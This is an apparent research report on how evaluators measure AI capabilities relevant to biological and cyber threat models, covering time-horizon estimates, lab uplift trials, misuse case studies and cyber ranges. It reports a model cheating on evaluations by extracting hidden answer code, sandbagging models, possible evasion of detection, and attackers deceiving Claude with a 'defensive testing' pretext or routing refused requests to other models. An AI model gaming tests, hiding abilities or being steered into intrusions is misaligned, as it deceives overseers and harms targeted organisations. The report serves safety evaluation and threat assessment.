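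Running out of hard tasks can also make an estimate too high, because the fitted curve continues past the last task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* first estimated a horizon of 150 minutes on short-answer tasks, with the model answering immediately instead of writing out its reasoning. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, assumed the model would fail all of them, and got about 19 minutes. Nobody has run those tasks, so 19 minutes isn't a measurement either. But the assumed failures changed the estimate eightfold, so the real tasks can't have constrained it much.

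### When the model cheats

In METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

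| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

A developer with a threshold at 40 hours could put this model on either side of it. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores and had to approve the published summary, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

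How to score cheating depends on the threat model. If the concern is that a model could do weeks of research, a stolen answer doesn't show that it can, though it might have been able to solve the task without cheating. If the concern is hacking, breaking into the hidden part of a test is evidence of the dangerous skill, and a developer who records only a failed programming task loses that evidence.

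The scoring rule also affects some models much more than others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that cheating rates in tests by the start-up Gray Swan ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra's low rate may reflect a real improvement, but METR warned in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean models had learned to evade detection.

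### Longer tasks and messier ones

METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

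Long tasks are expensive to calibrate. If three experts each spend a 40-hour week on one task, METR has to pay for 120 hours of skilled work to get one data point. It already uses estimates for some tasks that lack reliable human times. If it estimated every long task at twice its true length, the measured time horizon would also be roughly twice as long as it should be.

The update also includes open-ended work, where models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

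Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. METR accepts part of this criticism. Its tasks are self-contained and mostly have clear success criteria, and it has found that agents do worse when the work is messier. Its human times also come from people new to the task, who are usually slower than someone who already knows the project.

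So a time horizon can understate a model's ability to carry out one part of an attack and overstate its ability to carry out another. In the blackout example, building an exploit is a self-contained task with a clear result, so a test that ran out of hard tasks could understate how well the model would do it. But keeping the power off for weeks means responding to operators who are trying to restore it, and a long time horizon on programming tasks is weak evidence that a model could do that.

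### What a failure proves

A model that completes a task honestly can do it, but if it fails, testers can conclude that it lacks the ability only if the test would probably have revealed the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the skill. For example, asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a dictionary isn't. Testers can't try every reasonable prompt, so they can rarely prove that a capability is absent.

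A failure can still change the odds. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let s be the chance that a model with the ability would pass. If models without the ability never pass, the chance that this model has it after failing is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

The table starts from a 30% chance that the model has the ability.

| Chance that a capable model passes | Chance that the model is capable, after it fails |
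|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% |

A failure on the best of these tests is good evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a failure on the worst hardly changes the original estimate, even though the report would record both as failures. Extra attempts help only if they make a capable model more likely to pass, which they may not do if the model sandbags every time.

A pass can also be misleading. If one in ten models without the ability passes by cheating, a pass on the best test raises the probability that the model has the ability from 30% to 79%, so testers have to check how the model passed.

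David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian MPs in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". He is right that tests can't prove safety, but he understates the value of failures on easy stand-in tasks, which NIST considers useful for ruling out an ability. As models improve, they fail fewer easy tasks, so this kind of reassurance becomes scarcer. Zhang also notes that in the same month Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

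Testers rarely know how likely their test is to reveal an ability, but they can estimate this with planted abilities. A developer could train a copy of the exploit-writing model to hide its skill, mix it with ordinary models, and see whether its own testers recover the skill. The developer would need many trials. In AISI's main game, training on a correct example recovered the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models, but with only two cases, the 95% lower bound on the method's success rate is 22%. Even a long run of successes would show only how well the testers find abilities that someone has hidden in that way.

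## Non-state actors and biological weapons

A developer could test a model's biological skill perfectly and still be uncertain about the people who might use it. A non-state actor is an individual, criminal group or terrorist group that acts without a government's resources. Very few such actors have harmed anyone with a biological weapon, so developers have almost no past cases to check their threat models against.

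### Many possible attackers and few attacks

A government with a secret weapons programme has buildings, staff and territory that other countries can threaten. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), which summarises a policy analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other countries mostly have to deter a state programme. Deterrence works badly on someone who is anonymous or expects to die. A threat model for non-state actors therefore depends heavily on whether safeguards can keep the necessary information and materials from them.

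The risk also depends on how many people might try. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who fears that there are many malicious people of average ability. He argues that if AI gave all of them an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually do it.

Suppose 1,000 people want to start a deadly outbreak, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% a year. If AI raises each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to almost 10% a year, even though nearly all of them still fail.

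Nobody knows whether five or 1,000 non-state actors might attempt a biological attack. David Manheim, a researcher, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports that biosecurity practitioners also consider biological weapons poorly suited to most purposes. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and bombs and guns are cheaper and more predictable. AI makes attacks with those weapons easier too, so it may not lead anyone to choose biological ones. This argument applies well to a group with a political goal, but less well to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't care who they are.

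Governments may have better information about who is trying to acquire biological weapons, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is confidential. Outsiders who read a developer's threat model usually can't tell whether its assumptions about attackers come from intelligence or guesswork.

### What Aum Shinrikyo could and couldn't do

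The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose spending this report used earlier as a benchmark for attackers' budgets. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. Aum had also tried for years to make biological weapons but failed. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the failure a key data point because so few cases exist.

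*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) is the source of much of what outsiders know about the Aum cult's weapons programs. It draws on long interviews with members of the cult, some of them on death row. Aum had money, trained scientists, private premises and several years to work. Its chemists made a weapon that killed people, but its biologists did not.

CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, on the difference between making chemical and biological weapons. He said that a trained chemist can follow the recipe, whereas "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". This kind of skill is called tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Seiichi Endo, who led the cult's biological work, had trained in virology, but the cult was trying to work with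 bacteria. A threat model that listed him as "one trained biologist" would have overstated the cult's capability.

The case is harder to apply to an attacker with AI. Endo might have learned from a good model why an experiment had failed, which would have given him some of the knowledge he lacked, but he would still have needed to practise the techniques himself. One failed programme is also weak evidence of how often other groups with similar resources would fail.

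According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists predicted after the Tokyo attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No terrorist has done so with a biological weapon in the 31 years since the attack, so anyone who thought it nearly certain was wrong. But the record doesn't establish that the danger was small. If the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack had been 9% every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 31 years without one. Attackers in those years also lacked capable AI, so the record may be a poor guide to the risk from attackers who have it.

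### Plans on paper

Because past attacks are rare, researchers have turned to experiments. In a 2024 exercise at RAND, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest had teams of researchers play malicious non-state actors and plan a biological attack. All the teams had the internet, and some also had a chatbot. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

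That matched the general view at the time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that publicly available models didn't meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access, and cited a US national commission that had said much the same in January 2024. This conclusion applied to the chatbots of the day, which are now mainly of historical interest.

Results from studies without lab work have since changed a great deal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the computer-based study in which models often did better alone than with novices, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that novices scored about 5% without AI and 17% with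 it, so those with AI still got most answers wrong.

*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, May 2026) reports that experts averaged 22% on a well-known virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. Someone relying on such scores would expect a beginner with a chatbot to do well in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial

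Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a research non-profit, tested that expectation in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

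Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
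|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (not statistically significant) |
| Success on a typical task, estimated afterwards from pooled data | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result, but it did seem to help people get further. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. The pooled estimate of 1.42 implies about an 86% chance that AI helped at all, but the researchers chose this measure after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than one fixed in advance.

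### What the trial can exclude

Four of the 77 beginners with AI succeeded, so the true completion rate for such beginners under these conditions is probably below 13%. This rules out the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virus-makers in eight weeks. The pooled estimate also makes it unlikely that AI more than roughly tripled success on a typical task.

The trial can't rule out that AI doubled the completion rate, say from 5% to 10%. A trial of this size would detect such a doubling only about 36% of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that when so few people finish, one or two lucky participants can change the result.

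Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions were far too high for both groups, so people clearly underestimated how hard the work was. But both implied that AI would slightly more than double the completion rate. A ratio of that size is still inside the interval, so the trial can't settle whether the forecasters were wrong about how much AI helps.

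The trial is even less informative about rare successes. In the earlier example, AI raised each attacker's chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. An experiment with 77 people in each group would almost certainly record zero successes with or without AI. Researchers can only estimate chances that small by measuring success at each step and combining the results, which requires assumptions about how the steps fit together.

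If AI made each of seven independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, for example, the whole attack would be more than ten times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of this compounding. In the same pooled analysis, the estimated improvement across the three core tasks together was a factor of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, whereas compounding would give about 2.8.

The conditions were also easier than those of a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials without attracting attention. The tasks were separate and in some cases simplified, and nobody had to combine them into one project. But participants had only 156 hours and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, so an attacker with a year could do a lot more.

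The participants also did not get the most out of the models. Two in five never uploaded an image, though sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong in a dish of cells. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Repeating the trial would help, and it isn't especially expensive. METR (2026) puts the cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading written biology tests. But the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, during which developers released several generations of models. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models.

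### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many readers took the trial as confirmation that a lack of tacit knowledge was the main barrier. On this view, the models could supply the answers, but the beginners couldn't put them into practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and with RAND, checked this view against the participants' chat logs and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026).

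One core task required participants to choose the right materials and method before doing anything by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials and only 12 finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work. A reanalysis showed that many had requested several materials, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked.

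The success rate for the practical part was up to 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% in the original count (12 of 56). Sixty people in the group had requested materials. If all of them had made a workable choice and 41% had then succeeded, 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That is probably an overestimate, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, bad advice from the models caused a good part of the failure that looked like poor laboratory skill.

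Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. If they are right, the trial's result is out of date in a specific, predictable way. But they compared only the advice, and even with good advice, beginners still have to do the physical work themselves.

Newer models also have weaknesses that matter in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, the agents often showed that they had the knowledge they needed.

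For a threat model, the effect of the hint matters as much as the low score. A trained biologist might know what hint to give, but a beginner wouldn't, so the model could be very useful to an expert even if it is a poor guide for a novice.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that specialised knowledge is the greatest obstacle to making biological weapons. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so written instructions are rarely enough. Past weapons programmes were slow and expensive, and rarely achieved what their sponsors wanted however much they spent. Success also depended on a well-managed organisation in which specialists could work together and pass on their skills, which a person with a chatbot does not have.

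In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments have overstated the role of tacit knowledge, because much of what people call tacit can be put into words. One of their examples is the Norwegian extremist who built a large bomb in 2011 without formal training. The bomb shows that a determined amateur can master a dangerous technical task alone, but it is weaker evidence about biology, where the materials are alive and a failure may have no visible cause. Brent and McKelvey also argue that models available when they wrote could already guide a user through technically demanding laboratory work.

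In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) say that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so defenders shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience. Olvera had argued the other side earlier that year in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, pointing out that an attack involves many steps, most of them physical. If an attack has seven steps and each works half the time, the whole attack works less than 1% of the time.

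Olvera concludes that helping with a few steps leaves the odds of success very low, and this holds for any one attacker. If AI made two of the seven steps certain, an attacker's chance of success would rise from 0.8% to 3.1%. But the expected number of successful attacks would rise fourfold, which is less reassuring if there are many attackers.

People who disagree about whether tacit knowledge prevents biological attacks are partly talking about different attacks. Governments wanted weapons that they could make in quantity, store and deliver reliably, and those requirements caused much of the difficulty that historians describe. Someone who wants to cause a single outbreak may not share them. Evidence about Soviet factories is therefore a poor basis for judging the least demanding attack, as is evidence about basic laboratory skills for judging the most demanding one. A developer needs to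 say which attack its threat model describes before claiming that tacit knowledge will or won't prevent it.

The laboratory trial gives some support to each side. Scientists usually learn cell culture from a mentor, and the researchers expected beginners to struggle with it, but more than half succeeded with only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show careful handling. Revill and Jefferson argue more generally that information technology has eroded some parts of tacit knowledge, and the trial fits that view. But very few participants completed the whole core sequence, even in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked.

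On this evidence, the need for tacit knowledge still slows beginners down, though less than the trial's headline result suggested. This barrier can also weaken even if the attackers don't change, as models get better at giving feedback on photographs and failed experiments, so a threat model that relies on it needs an expiry date, as a test result does.

### From novices to trained scientists

Most of this evidence is about beginners, because developers first worried that AI would give dangerous abilities to people who had none. They now also worry about people with skills and money. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons.

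These statements are compatible because, under the May rewording, a model reaches the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists, and saving a capable team time isn't enough. But this means a developer can say that a model gives significant uplift to the adversaries most likely to succeed, even though the model stays below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of people using its models for biological work from countries where the company doesn't offer its service. All involved working scientists, most of them with links to state programmes or institutions. None involved a known terrorist, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

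| Case | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| A proposal to alter a mosquito-borne virus at a military institute, sent through a reseller's platform | Later helped edit the research and wrote software for the platform | Blocked the proposal, after which the platform sent refused requests to other companies' models |
| A researcher planning work on bird flu in mammals | Helped for weeks with study design, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
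| A grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system | Drafted the whole application in about an hour | Let it through, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| A state-supported project on venoms, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones | Mostly let it through |
| A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme | Helped with the design and with progress reports that were deliberately vague about the toxins | Mostly let it through |

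The first case is a real example of the combination of models discussed earlier. The platform's developers tested their software to make sure requests Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model. The operator was back within days after Anthropic banned the accounts. A threat model that assumed one user, one model and one account would not have covered how this group worked.

The last two cases got through because Anthropic had designed its biological filter mainly for a different adversary, beginners trying to recreate known weapons. Anthropic says it can't reliably infer a user's intent from highly technical requests, and compares the problem to the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A filter is unlikely to detect a project's purpose from a scientist's questions if the scientist doesn't know that purpose.

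The cases don't show how much danger AI added. Anthropic judged that the help in the bird flu case was mostly clerical, and says the five cases aren't evidence of an imminent biological threat. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The word "possible" in the Irish Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is necessary because the same research could have led to vaccines.

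David Stiefel of NTI writes in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that people should neither dismiss Anthropic's findings nor overreact to them, and that there is now clear evidence that some actors will try to misuse AI. The hacking and fraud described elsewhere in Anthropic's report support that claim. In biology, the evidence clearly shows only that scientists hid their identities and got around the company's controls, which they might have done just to get a better research assistant than they could get legally.

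The absence of terrorists from the five cases is only weak evidence that none have tried, because Anthropic can see only the activity it detects on its own service. Someone using an open-weight model on a private computer wouldn't appear.

Even so, Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can't say the same of today's models. It now wants to offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it has verified, partly by checking their institution. That would hinder resellers and beginners working alone. It would do much less to stop the radicalised microbiologist in Zhang's example profile, who has a university post and a legitimate reason to ask.

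## Cyber attackers who use AI agents

Anthropic's records include many confirmed cyberattacks but no confirmed biological attack, so a threat model for cyberattacks can draw on far more evidence about real adversaries. However, investigators usually judge intruders by their methods, and AI has made those methods a less reliable guide.

### Judging attackers by their techniques

An intruder who sends fake emails may be a beginner, but one who steals an administrator's password and moves quietly from machine to machine is more likely to be a skilled team. Threat modelers use the same reasoning in reverse when they assume that a group with little skill can't manage the difficult steps.

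Investigators can't reliably infer an attacker's skill from the techniques used when the attacker may be an AI-enabled actor, a human adversary who hands part of the planning or execution of an attack to AI systems. Suppose one attacker in ten is a skilled team, and 90% of skilled teams use a difficult technique, compared with 5% of other attackers. An investigator who sees the technique can be 67% sure that a skilled team used it. If AI agents raise the share of other attackers who use it to 50%, the investigator can be only 17% sure.

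### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Five years ago, using 16 techniques might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation.

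The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques was no better a predictor.

Between the first and second half of the year, the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56%. Attackers also used AI more in the later stages of an attack. Its use for finding accounts inside a victim's network rose 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell 8.6%. Guru and colleagues call this shift "subtle", and most attackers still used AI mainly for preparation. In all, 560 accounts used it to write malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others in the same network).

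These accounts aren't a random sample of hackers. As with the biological cases, Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service, and it also needed enough detail to classify what each account did.

Better detection could account for much of the rise in risk scores. Suppose 200 low-risk and 250 higher-risk attackers use the service in each half-year, and the company catches all the low-risk ones. If it catches 40% of the higher-risk attackers in the first half and all of them in the second, the higher-risk share of banned accounts rises from 33% to 56%, though the attackers haven't changed. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase, but they also saw more attackers asking for help operating inside networks.

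Anthropic designed the risk score to show which cases deserve attention, and it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Activities such as lateral movement carry some of the highest weights in the score, which may partly explain why accounts using AI for them score highly.

The comparison of 16 techniques with 20 is limited because it counts only what attackers did with Claude, and a skilled team may do its hardest work with tools it already has. The study gives good reason to stop treating a long list of techniques as proof of skill, but it is weaker evidence of how much more dangerous attackers became.

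### What the AI did and what people decided

The highest-scoring account holder in the study was a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the first signs of the group's campaign to mid-September 2025. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own.

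The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some intrusions succeeded. Claude examined networks, broke into them, stole credentials and chose what to do next, while people stepped in at a few key moments.

If operators' time were the only limit, handing 80% to 90% of the work to AI would let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations. But the AI didn't necessarily do 80% to 90% of the difficult work, since choosing a target worth the risk may take an hour and still matter more than a week of searching through files.

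GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many. It stood out because it built software that let Claude operate ordinary hacking tools and link one stage of the attack to the next. Guru and colleagues expect this kind of software to become the best sign of a dangerous attacker. But anyone can now download frameworks that do much of the same work, so having such software may also soon stop distinguishing dangerous attackers from others.

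Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes several later campaigns, in which attackers gave AI agents different amounts of freedom.

| Attacker | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian espionage group | Ran much of the phishing, organised stolen data, and rebuilt malware when security products detected it | Chose each target and improved the agents' instructions |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | In one theft, did nearly all the work of taking login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours | Set broad goals and demanded payment |
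| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock | Built the system, used its findings and took part in intrusions |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | Helped attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days | Set the scope for each target and sought access to an unreleased Claude model, without success |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Looked for weaknesses and helped write the software for attacks on political organisations | Chose the targets and published stolen data |

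People still made the decisions that mattered most to them, mainly whom to attack, how to make money from it, and whether the results were any good. In every case a person wanted the attack, whereas in the Hugging Face intrusion the models chose the victim. More autonomous attacks weren't always more harmful. In several of the most serious cases a person directed every step, so a developer that looks only for fully autonomous attacks would miss them.

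Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The best evidence is the hacktivist, who got inside at least 14 of 42 targets while working alone. The other cases are less clear. One of the two undergraduates had already interned at a security company. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates ran a large password-harvesting operation but left the address of his own server exposed, a basic mistake that the AI didn't prevent.

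The attacks mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated software. The hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, and the Chinese-speaking group found unknown flaws in a major security product. But none of the campaigns depended on a wholly new kind of attack, and AI mainly reduced the amount of human work.

Attackers also avoided paying for the AI. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use an AI service and charge the use to a customer's account. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys partway through an attack. A profile that assumes an adversary has $1,000 for computing would therefore underestimate a group that can steal keys. The model provider would also see the activity under an innocent customer's name.

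Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so we can't infer from them how common such campaigns are. They do show what attackers could achieve without the company's best models, since all the hacking cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos.

### The 32-step attack

Evaluators can't learn from records of misuse what the newest models would do for an attacker with unrestricted access, so they build practice networks called cyber ranges. The UK AI Security Institute's 20-hour simulated attack, mentioned earlier, takes place on a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An agent has to complete all 32 steps of the attack to take over the network.

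In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, written with AISI's US counterpart, added results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

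| Model | Complete takeovers | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%, so these results alone don't prove that the newer Mythos Preview was better. A second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, provides stronger evidence. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version had never finished it.

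The Last Ones is easier than a real attack in several ways. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers deliberately left a route through it. Nobody is watching for intruders, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Suppose the newer Mythos Preview does succeed 60% of the time, and defenders have a 5% chance of catching it at each of the 32 steps. Its chance of taking over the network would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance of being caught at each step, it would still be about 43%. The range has no defenders, so its results can't show which figure is closer.

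AISI's next test was much harder. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that staff spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

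GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at 78% under the test's conditions. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The institute's staff build such tests professionally, and their failed prediction is a clear example of experts underestimating AI capability.

Zero Energy still had no human or AI defenders, only automated protection on its machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a real company's network. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and the network had no real users or cloud services. A configuration mistake also let the agents reach internal systems they should have had to break into. The result is therefore much better evidence of what a model can do once inside a network than of whether it can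 break in.

Some differences between the test and real attacks may make the models look weaker than they are. The agents worked without help, and a skilled person directing them, or better software around them, could improve the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. Haigh also said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

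### How long a restriction buys time

Companies can restrict access to their strongest hacking models, but criminals may later get similar abilities from an open-weight model, whose safeguards they can remove. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates this delay by finding the older closed model that each new open-weight model matches.

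GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short tests of individual hacking skills. On the simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The institute therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It tested only two open-weight models for the new estimate and didn't try hard to get the most out of them, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

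Defenders have those few months to prepare. Suppose a company gives a new model only to trusted defenders, and a hospital needs six months to replace its vulnerable equipment. If criminals can download a model of similar ability eight months later, the hospital finishes two months before they can, but if they can download one after only four months, the hospital is exposed for two months. The hospital has even less time if a rival company releases a similar model to everyone, or if attackers steal access to the restricted one.

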